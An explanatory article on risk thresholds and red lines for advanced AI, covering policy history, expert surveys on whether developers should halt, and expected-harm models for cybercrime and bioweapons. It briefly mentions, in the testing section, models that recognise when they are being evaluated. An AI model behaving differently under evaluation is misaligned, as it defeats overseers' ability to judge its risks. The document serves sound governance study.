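# Risk Thresholds and Legal Red Lines for Advanced AI, and Whether Developers Would Halt When They Are Crossed

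## What are risk thresholds and red lines for advanced AI?

In AI governance, a threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer must test its system more closely, add safeguards, or stop. A red line is a limit that the developer must not cross, whatever safeguards it has. Both ideas come from older fields. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors state how much risk they will accept, and arms-control treaties prohibit certain weapons outright. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to apply these ideas to advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them.

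One reason to set a risk threshold early is that a developer learns what a new model can do only once training is well under way. By then it has already spent heavily, and its competitors may be close behind. A developer that waits until then to decide how much danger is too much has strong reasons to set the limit high.

### Four kinds of line

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a *risk threshold* as a limit on those two quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from cybercrime, in which an AI system may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that criminals do economic damage of size X. The limit applies to the increase because criminals also cause economic damage without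 AI.

A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do, and Schuett and colleagues pair the capability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by a well-funded criminal group. Some practitioners use the term for the capability alone and treat the safeguards as the required response. The definition matters when a model has the dangerous skill and its developer has installed every required safeguard. The developer has then crossed a threshold defined by the skill alone, but not one defined as the skill without adequate safeguards.

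A *training-compute threshold* is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a United States executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is a poor proxy for danger, because more efficient methods can give a small training run abilities that once needed a large one. Compute thresholds are therefore better for selecting models for closer review than for deciding which of them are too dangerous.

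Schuett and colleagues define a *red line* as a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, where states chose to forbid a risk rather than manage it.

Other writers use "red line" differently. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), written by members of its council on AI, divides red lines into uses that people must not make of AI and behaviours that an AI system must not show, such as breaking into computers, even at a user's request. A model that can break into computers but never does would cross a red line on capabilities but not one on behaviour. The council members want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere, but concede that several of their own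 examples fall short. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Schuett and colleagues note that no definition of a red line is universally accepted, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert session at the 2025 AI Action Summit, gives the same caution about all the threshold terms.

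### How thresholds entered AI policy

In 2023 the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety. The 28 governments that signed its Bletchley Declaration agreed that they urgently needed to work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. The Group of Seven adopted guiding principles for developers the same year. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed a short list of international red lines. Thresholds became a central topic two months later at the AI Seoul Summit, where 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement that took up the idea. Sixteen developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for severe risks and, as a last resort, to stop.

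The Seoul documents did not specify how a company should decide where to set a threshold. In a June 2024 proposal, Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm to be avoided, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to depend on them. Developers can test for capabilities, but a capability matters only because of the harm it might cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They call this the indirect use of risk thresholds. In the direct use, a company estimates the risk of a particular model and compares the estimate with the limit. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them in either case, and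 they expect the direct use to grow if the estimates improve.

### From a harm to a decision

The proposal implies a chain of reasoning from a harm judged unacceptable to a decision about a model. The cybercrime example shows how this reasoning works and how much judgement it requires.

Somebody has to choose X and Y, because no measurement can determine how much loss a society will accept in return for the technology's benefits. Participants in the OECD session described thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and warned that a precise figure can conceal the value judgement behind it. In 1980, for example, an advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed trial safety goals for reactors. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee suggested spending up to $1 million to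 avert one delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert one early death. It also gave a single accident with many early deaths somewhat more weight than many accidents with one or two. Each of these choices is defensible, but none followed from the engineering. The committee also used pairs of limits, with an upper limit above which a risk was unacceptable and a lower limit as the goal. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which a developer whose risk falls between two limits must add safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

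With the harm settled, analysts need a risk model: an account of how the harm could come about, with a probability for each step. Jackson and colleagues insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, since harm also requires an attacker, a target and a weak defence. One set of risk models that they review covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and estimates four things: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed at each step, and how much damage a success does. In the simplest version, expected damage is the product of the four:

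expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per successful attack

where each p is the chance of getting through one step. Take an invented attack with five steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The whole attack then succeeds in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵). If an AI model raises the odds at two of the steps from 0.5 to 0.8, the figure becomes 8%, and expected damage grows by a factor of about 2.6 before a single new criminal has joined in. The sum is easy, but its inputs are not. An analyst must choose which attacks to model at all, and the multiplication above treats the steps as independent of one another. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Dropping it is expensive: a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs whose correlation someone would have to estimate, and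 one with ten parameters has 45.

Developers set the capability threshold by working backwards from the risk model. If better odds at those two steps would push expected damage past the limit, the developer identifies the AI capability that would produce those odds and places the threshold there, or somewhat lower to leave a margin. The developer must also judge how wide to make the margin and what kind of attacker to assume, since help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may do nothing for a professional. Developers often describe this threshold with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase addresses the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

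The next step is to test the model. For cyberattacks, developers of risk models have used sets of practice problems such as Cybench and BountyBench, and have asked experts to translate scores into probabilities of real-world success. These scores are good evidence that a capability exists but weak evidence of how often anyone would use it or with what result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that experts at its workshop also worried about tests on which every new model scores near the top, developers who under-report, and models that recognise when they are being evaluated. The more important question is what a person can do with the model's help, and studies with human participants come closer to answering it.

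According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an organisation following established standards sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. For advanced AI, someone must still judge whether the safeguards are adequate and whether an ambiguous test result counts as crossing a threshold, even though in this process the final decision should be little more than a comparison with the criteria.

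If a company publishes only a capability threshold, saying it will act when a model reaches a certain skill, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. They also need to see the harm the company had in mind and the risk model that connects the skill to that harm. Schuett and colleagues found that much of the work on how AI could lead to harm is inaccessible to the public, and that clear reasons for a given capability threshold are often lacking.

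### Why aviation has numbers and AI does not

Aircraft safety provides the standard example of a risk threshold that works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), equates this with an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures: one in ten million for those that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people on board, and one in 100,000 for those that could cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

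The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours. The calculation assumes, as a round number, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is one in a billion per hour. The FAA calls these numbers guidelines and accepts a design that meets them as only partial evidence of compliance. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Evacuations depend on too many factors for the FAA to work out a probability, so it exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the probability rules and instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations. A capability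 threshold with its list of safeguards is more like this exemption than like the one-in-a-billion figure.

Engineers can calculate such probabilities because they can list the ways a component fails and have long records of how often it has done so. Neither is available for AI. The OECD session participants pointed out that advanced systems are by definition new and keep changing, that data on past incidents are scarce, and that a general-purpose system has no single job whose failures one could list. Jackson and colleagues add a problem that may not go away with time. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether an AI system contributed to an attack, and as criminals come to use AI routinely, figures for attacks without it will disappear. Analysts will then have no baseline for measuring the increase that a risk threshold is supposed to limit.

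Some participants in the OECD session were unpersuaded by the argument that AI is too new for thresholds, because nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The historical record partly supports them. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission had too little operating experience to quantify accident risks, so it assumed the worst plausible accident and designed for that. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom's atomic energy authority suggested a quantitative criterion in 1967, and in 1973 the American regulator's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Yet according to the NRC history, no method for quantifying the safety of the common type of reactor existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Stephen Hanauer,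 a technical adviser to the Commission, wondering in 1972 whether it dared to begin the study before it really knew how.

So regulators and engineers proposed numerical targets before they could check them, and those targets guided the later calculations. But the NRC didn't adopt its final policy on safety goals until 1986, nineteen years after Farmer's suggestion and seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island pushed the matter forward. The 1975 study also succeeded by breaking a reactor into thousands of components and adding up chains of failures. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this approach will carry over without major changes, because a large language model has opaque internal logic and operates in open-ended settings. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good reason to start debating acceptable levels of risk now, but it gives much less reason to expect reliable estimates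 soon.

### How developers and lawmakers use the idea in 2026

By September 2026 two methods for linking capabilities to quantified harm had emerged. One builds scenarios step by step, as in the cyberattack example. The other uses Bayesian networks, which map how variables influence one another and attach a probability to each link. Its designers hope to calculate when a risk passes a set level and to tie that level to a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which method is better or on what the state of the art is, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods. Developers publish their tests and safeguards in safety frameworks, where the thresholds remain largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Companies have thus adopted the final part of the 2024 proposal, reliance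 on capability thresholds, much more readily than the part that was supposed to justify those thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53 describes catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It defines severity with numbers but probability only in words, so it provides only part of a risk threshold.

### What a crossed line can stop, and who draws it

"Halt" can refer to three acts, and a threshold that triggers one need not trigger the others. A developer can stop training a model, decline to release a finished one, or withdraw one already in use. Schuett and colleagues asked separately about pausing development, deploying a system and shutting it down. Stopping a training run prevents a capability from appearing, but the developer must act on partial evidence. Withholding a release allows full testing, but the company's staff may keep using the model and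 a thief could steal it. A developer has the best evidence when withdrawing a model, because people have already used it, but those people may also have done harm with it. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal is hardly possible because copies stay on other people's machines.

Who sets a limit matters as much as what the limit is. Developers write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. A third party, such as a panel of scientists or a standards body, can set a limit without a commercial stake in where it falls, but cannot enforce it unless a government or a contract gives it that power. One of the expert surveys uses the term *intolerable risk threshold* for a limit that a third party sets and that requires an immediate halt when crossed. A legislature can turn a limit into a legal red line, with penalties for crossing it. Koessler and colleagues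 consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, arguing that a company should not decide how much danger the public should bear. For now, though, developers have most of the evidence about what their models can do, and a regulator that wants to set a threshold has to get that evidence from them.

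## What do experts say when they are surveyed?

Since 2024, researchers have surveyed or interviewed several groups of experts about thresholds and red lines for advanced AI. Most respondents favor a limit fixed in advance, and they agree most strongly that someone outside the company should be able to check it. They agree much less about what a developer should do once a model reaches the limit.

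### Who took part

The survey with the widest range of measures appeared in November 2024. Its researchers invited 303 experts, and 76 responded, from the fields of AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, and discrimination and bias. They rated 27 measures for reducing the risks of general-purpose AI, separately for each of four risks, and judged whether each measure was technically feasible. One measure was the intolerable risk threshold, a third-party limit that requires an immediate halt if breached. Only six of the 76 respondents came from industry, so the results mostly show what outsiders think would work on developers.

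Schuett and colleagues asked only about thresholds, and in much more detail. In September and October 2024, respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the scores. They had invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. About a quarter worked in academia, and the public sector, the private sector and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and a quarter. "Private sector" is used broadly, since the respondents who agreed to be named include staff of the consultancy PwC as well as Microsoft, Google and IBM.

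A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered a single danger, AI systems that carry out AI research. Seven participants worked at one of the five companies that the study counts as frontier developers (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left such a company. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

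A larger and newer study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It covers which risks matter most and who should address them, so it bears on thresholds only indirectly.

None of these samples is random. An expert who thinks thresholds are pointless has little reason to work through 98 statements about them, and Schuett and colleagues concede that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, an omission that may have implied they were. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. The scores and percentages below therefore describe the people who answered, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for them as estimates of what the whole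 field believes.

### Would thresholds reduce risk?

Between 51% and 78% of respondents to the November 2024 survey agreed that intolerable risk thresholds would reduce risk, depending on which of the four risks they were considering. For third-party audits, the range was 62% to 87%. Both ends of that range are about ten percentage points higher, but in a sample of 76 that is at most eight people, and the two ranges mostly overlap. The figures are decent evidence that respondents thought both measures worthwhile, but weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

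The researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that someone competent oversaw it. An expert who was certain that every developer would ignore its threshold could therefore still agree that a properly enforced threshold would reduce risk. The 51% to 78% reflects how effective experts think thresholds would be under those conditions, and doesn't show how many expect companies to comply.

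Some of the same respondents raised that doubt in their written comments, questioning whether a company under competitive pressure would really halt. Others wrote that thresholds suit CBRN risks better than bias, or warned that compliance could turn into box-ticking. Some also asked for third-party evaluation and for red lines set in law. The comments are useful as a list of concerns, but they don't measure how common each concern was, because respondents chose whether to write anything and the researchers summarised the comments partly with an AI model.

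In the survey's most lopsided result, 97% considered intolerable risk thresholds technically feasible. This is hard to reconcile with a survey that Schuett and colleagues ran at around the same time. Their respondents agreed that risk thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate because there are no reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23), and that capability thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate because of the limitations of existing model tests (1.21). One participant in a public consultation that ran alongside their survey said of harm that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

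The two results may be answers to different questions. It is feasible for a third party to write down a limit and for a developer to stop when told that a model has crossed it. Finding out whether a model has crossed it is harder, and respondents who have just been asked to imagine a well-executed measure may assume that this can be done.

Experts in the Delphi study judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments take no further steps against them. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome include more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. A regulator that accepted these estimates would conclude that most of the listed risks already exceed almost any threshold borrowed from aviation or nuclear power. If it rejected them, it would need another source of estimates, and respondents to the threshold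 survey doubted that a reliable one existed.

### Who should set a threshold, and who should check it?

The averages in the threshold survey need some care because respondents agreed with most of its statements. Only five of the 98 statements averaged −0.42 or lower, and all five contain the word "solely" or "single". Respondents disliked exclusive arrangements and were fairly favourable to everything else. They agreed both that risk thresholds for AI should build on those of other industries (0.61) and that thresholds from other industries might not be applicable to AI (0.82). These views are compatible, but people who tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement would also give both answers. The difference between two scores is therefore more informative than the fact that both are positive.

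On the question of who should set thresholds, the distances are large:

- panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people: 1.08
- governments and companies together: −0.03
- governments alone: −0.42
- companies for now, and governments eventually: −1.03
- companies alone: −1.43

The lowest-scoring option is close to existing practice for the thresholds in safety frameworks. Adding a promise that governments will take over later barely improved its score. But respondents did not want governments to set the thresholds either, and they were lukewarm about having governments set outer bounds and companies fill in the detail.

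Respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). Both scores were among the highest in the survey, but the statements are worded in a way that makes them easy to agree with. Few people would deny that a conflict of interest *can* influence a process, and the statement about downplaying risks covers companies that do so unintentionally. A respondent who thinks developers are honest but optimistic could strongly agree with both. The scores show that experts consider the problem real, but not how often it occurs.

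Respondents most strongly supported the statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors (1.56). The questionnaire explained this as giving outsiders the information they need to check whether a model has exceeded a threshold. Respondents preferred that accredited third parties do the checking (1.28), rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Support fell to 0.46 when the statement allowed unaccredited auditors, so respondents seem to care about who vouches for the auditor as well as about the auditor's independence. The November 2024 survey, which asked different people a different question, also found high ratings for third-party audits, and support for external checks is the most consistent finding in this group of studies.

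The experts in MIT's larger sample placed primary responsibility for addressing AI risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and MIT concludes that this mismatch misaligns the responsible parties' incentives. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Respondents to the threshold survey similarly wanted less input from the public at large (0.66) than from academic institutions (1.43) or the people most affected (1.04).

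Schuett and colleagues also compared private-sector respondents with everyone else and reported the clearest differences.

| Statement (shortened) | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models with openly available weights | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a capability threshold is exceeded | 0.50 | 1.33 |
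| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Private-sector respondents were less supportive than the others of outside notification and of the two kinds of threshold that would most easily bring a company to a regulator's attention. They were also less worried about the quality of testing. Commercial interest may explain these differences, but the comparison is very small. The averages appear to come from only about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, because each private-sector average is a whole number of twelfths and each of the other averages is a whole number of thirty-thirds. With 98 statements to compare, a few gaps would look clear by chance.

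None of the five statements concerns pausing, but the two groups may still disagree about it, because a comparison of this size would detect only a large difference. The "private sector" group includes consultants, so the survey cannot isolate the opinion of people who work for the companies that would have to pause.

### What should happen when a model crosses a line?

The survey's exact wording matters most for the question of whether a developer should halt. The table gives the average score for the most relevant statements.

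| Statement (shortened) | Average |
|---|---|
| **If a model exceeds a risk threshold:** scrutinise it further before release | 1.49 |
| **If a model crosses a red line:** notify the board of directors | 1.38 |
| notify an independent public body | 1.35 |
| pause development and deployment until the model no longer crosses it | 1.27 |
| **If a model exceeds a capability threshold:** add safeguards | 1.23 |
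| prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) | 0.97 |
| pause development and deployment, if adequate safeguards are impossible | 0.83 |
| **If a model exceeds any threshold:** make it public | 0.81 |
| **Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule** | 0.00 |

Respondents gave a clearly higher score to pausing at a red line than to pausing at a capability threshold, even one crossed without adequate safeguards. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, because a respondent who accepts that no safeguard can excuse crossing a red line has more or less accepted that the developer should stop. The 0.83 for the capability threshold is more informative, since a company could really find that its model has the dangerous skill and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

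An average of 0.83 is also compatible with quite different distributions of opinion. The average would be 0.83 if 83% of respondents somewhat agreed and the rest were neutral, with nobody objecting to a pause. It would also be 0.83 if 45% strongly agreed, 20% somewhat agreed, 12% were neutral, 19% somewhat disagreed and 4% strongly disagreed, in which case nearly a quarter would object.

The statements about pausing "development and deployment" combine two kinds of halt that other statements in the survey separated. Respondents supported keeping a finished model from the public more than stopping a company from building one. They gave 0.79 to using capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model, 0.71 to using them to decide whether to withdraw one, and only 0.50 to using them to decide whether to pause development. Answers to the last statement had the second-widest spread in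 the survey, and 21.7% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. For red lines, withdrawing a deployed system (1.07) also scored a little above pausing development (0.93).

The score for pausing development at a red line is sensitive to phrasing. It was 0.93 when respondents were asked whether red lines should be used to determine if development pauses, and 1.27 when they were asked what a company should do after crossing one. The second question also mentioned deployment, which may have made pausing more attractive. Attrition may also have contributed, since about 138 people answered the earlier question and about 115 the later one, and those who had tired of the idea of thresholds had probably stopped by then.

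Respondents averaged 0.00 on the statement that exceeding a risk threshold should *not* be part of a strict decision rule, such as one that forbids deployment, because current risk estimates are unreliable. Disagreement is hard to interpret because the statement combined a position with a reason. Someone who disagreed might have wanted a strict rule despite poor estimates, or might have thought the estimates better than the statement implied. The statement was not among the five that drew the most neutral answers, so most respondents must have taken a side, with agreement and disagreement roughly balancing out.

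This can be reconciled with the November 2024 survey, where majorities thought that a limit requiring an immediate halt would reduce each of the four risks. Respondents to that survey had to imagine a halt rule run by someone competent, whereas the sentence that respondents rated in the threshold survey included a reminder that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. An expert could consistently believe that an automatic halt would make AI safer and that adopting one on current evidence would be a mistake. Support for a strict rule therefore seems to depend on how much respondents trust the measurement behind it, though neither survey tested this directly.

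Schuett and colleagues write in their summary that experts agreed that companies should report a breach, but did not agree on what else companies should do. This is a cautious reading of their scores, which include 1.27 for a pause at a red line and 1.23 for extra safeguards at a capability threshold, though it fits the division over strict rules. Respondents also agreed that government authorities should be able to enforce the required action (1.46), and that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13).

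The public consultation supports the cautious reading. It put open questions to 45 participants, three of whom are also among the survey's named respondents. When asked to suggest requirements for systems that exceed a threshold, 15 participants proposed continuous monitoring and testing, 13 accountability or liability, and 10 detailed safeguards. Five proposed compulsory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. The researchers do not list a halt among the main suggestions. Participants may have taken a halt for granted, but agreeing with a proposal on a questionnaire takes less conviction than making it unprompted.

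### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

The threshold survey found general support for having red lines (1.01). Field and colleagues found their interviewees split on red lines, although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The participants' objections were mostly practical. One was that a red line has to be precise to be enforceable, but making it precise takes it further from the actual danger. A company can check whether a model has reached a given test score, but the score is only loosely related to runaway self-improvement. The term "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but it is very hard to measure. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A researcher at a frontier company expected it to be "a nightmare"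 to get people to verify that they were following the rules.

The other difficulty was timing. A former employee of a frontier company said that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development", but that lines set too late are useless by the time they are needed. A current employee argued that even if AI systems do automate AI research, this may turn out not to matter much, and a ban adopted beforehand would have sacrificed progress for nothing. The timing is harder to get right for self-improvement than for many other dangers, because the people who fear it most expect little time between a harmless system and an uncontrollable one.

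Employer may have influenced these views, but the study offers only limited evidence on how. The seven people it identifies when quoting opinions on red lines are two current and three former employees of frontier companies and two nonprofit researchers, with no academics. Views on the underlying technology differed more clearly by employer. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. An academic who thinks the danger is remote and a company researcher who thinks it is close could both oppose a red line for opposite reasons, and a chart of positions by employer would show them as agreeing. The study's charts also rely on an AI model, Claude, which sorted the transcripts into positions, and one author alone developed the themes.

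Several critics preferred rules on transparency. Five participants clearly favoured them over fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised the subject, and suggested compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but some of them may also want red lines. The interview findings are closest to those of the threshold survey on reporting. Respondents to that survey wanted a developer that crosses a red line to inform its board, an independent body and the government.

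The interviews do not clearly refute the survey's support for red lines. Field and colleagues told participants that a red line was a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments", which is looser than a capability that no safeguard can make acceptable. They asked about only one risk, which is unusually hard to measure. They also had people explain their views for most of an hour, which tends to bring out reservations that a five-point scale cannot record. Someone who chose "somewhat agree" in 2024 might have sounded quite sceptical in an interview.

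The interviews reveal a gap in the checks that survey respondents wanted. Respondents strongly supported checking thresholds before deployment (1.46) and gave noticeably less support to checking during training (0.83). Yet of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Interviewees mentioned the competitive advantage a company would lose by releasing such a model in 12 transcripts, and the financial pressure to sell it in 10. If the half who expect internal use are right, a developer could use its most capable model for months without deploying it publicly, and so without reaching the point at which most experts want it checked.

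## Why might thresholds suit weapons risks better than bias?

Most respondents to the November 2024 survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) thought that an intolerable risk threshold would reduce harmful bias and discrimination. But some commented that a threshold would work better for CBRN risks, and there are reasons to expect this.

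A weapons attack is an event with a beginning and an end. Somebody has to choose an agent, obtain it, prepare it and release it, and failure at any step can end the attempt. Few people try, and almost everyone agrees that no such attack is tolerable. Bias, by contrast, builds up over thousands of ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and medical care, each of which may look reasonable on its own. Whether a difference between two groups is unfair depends on the setting, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about it.

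A developer can also block help with producing pathogens without most customers noticing. Bias arises in the ordinary uses that customers pay for, so a developer can't remove it by refusing a class of requests.

### Expected deaths in an invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people would like to carry out a biological attack, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year, and that a success kills 100,000 people. These figures are purely illustrative. Expected deaths are then:

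1,000 × 1/100,000 × 100,000 = 1,000 a year

If a new AI model doubles each attacker's chance of success, expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and the model is responsible for the increase. A regulator that had decided beforehand that no model may add more than 100 expected deaths a year would not allow this one.

In practice nobody knows the inputs, and the result changes in direct proportion to each of them. With ten would-be attackers instead of 1,000, the same model adds only ten expected deaths a year and stays within the limit. The regulator would not learn much by waiting either, because a decade with no successful attack is likely whether or not the model is dangerous. In the example, an attack succeeds about once a century without the model and once every 50 years with it, so the chance of such a decade is about 90% without the model and 82% with it.

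### How researchers derive a threshold from expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to real risks. They want a minimum threshold that all developers could share and outsiders could check. For each type of attack, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. They then multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet and lower for tighter access. It can be higher than 1 for published weights because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

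For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure capability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed all 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 did in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year. To bring the added damage below $1 billion, a figure they take from California's SB 53, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

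Anterola and colleagues describe these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and some favor the conclusion. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defenders' use of AI is most mature. Excluding those crimes still leaves about $18 billion. The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the statute's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small ones.

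The threshold they finally propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Expected harm explains why this ability matters, but the threshold is based on an observed change in what models can do. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues meant by the indirect use of risk thresholds.

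The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough to meet the requirement. But with their method, the lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded even once, so one lucky run still meets it. Requiring a lower end above 5% would come closer to their intention. On their figures, Mythos Preview would exceed that limit and GPT-5.5 would not.

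For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet set such a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI models already help a lot with planning, but acquiring, preparing and delivering an agent involve physical obstacles and hands-on skill, so better planning may not raise the overall chance of success by much. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are reducing these obstacles, and that an attacker who fails by one route may have another. No available test combines coverage of all the stages, independent validation and room for better models to score higher. Analysts who misjudge cybercrime can also correct their estimates against later losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to allow a comparable correction.

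Expected-harm modelling works better for cybercrime, which mostly consists of many small harms, than for the rare catastrophes that thresholds are supposed to suit best. This complicates the argument for treating weapons and bias differently, because gradual harm is not enough to rule out a numerical threshold. Unlike bias, however, cybercrime has a common unit of harm, so analysts can add up stolen dollars without first agreeing on whether each theft was unfair.

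### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has had a numerical test for bias since 1978. The test, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb in Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines for spotting *disparate impact*. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) explains this as the disproportionate harm that a neutral practice, such as an aptitude test, does to a protected group. The employer need not have intended the harm. Under the rule, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, one group's selection rate is "substantially" different from another's if the ratio between them is below 80%.

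Suppose a hiring tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 0.75, so the rule flags the tool. If it advanced 48% of women instead, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the tool would pass. In the EEOC's own example, which Mondaq's *EEOC's Guidance On Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, an employer gives a personality test to 80 White and 40 Black applicants, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold.

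The ratio does not account for the number of people involved. If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women advance, the ratio is 0.75, and one more woman would raise it to a passing 0.83. If 1,200 of 2,000 men and 960 of 2,000 women advance, the ratio passes at 0.80 even though 240 fewer women than men advance. The EEOC cautioned that it might not accept a passing ratio as sufficient proof that a tool is lawful, and noted that courts often use statistical significance instead.

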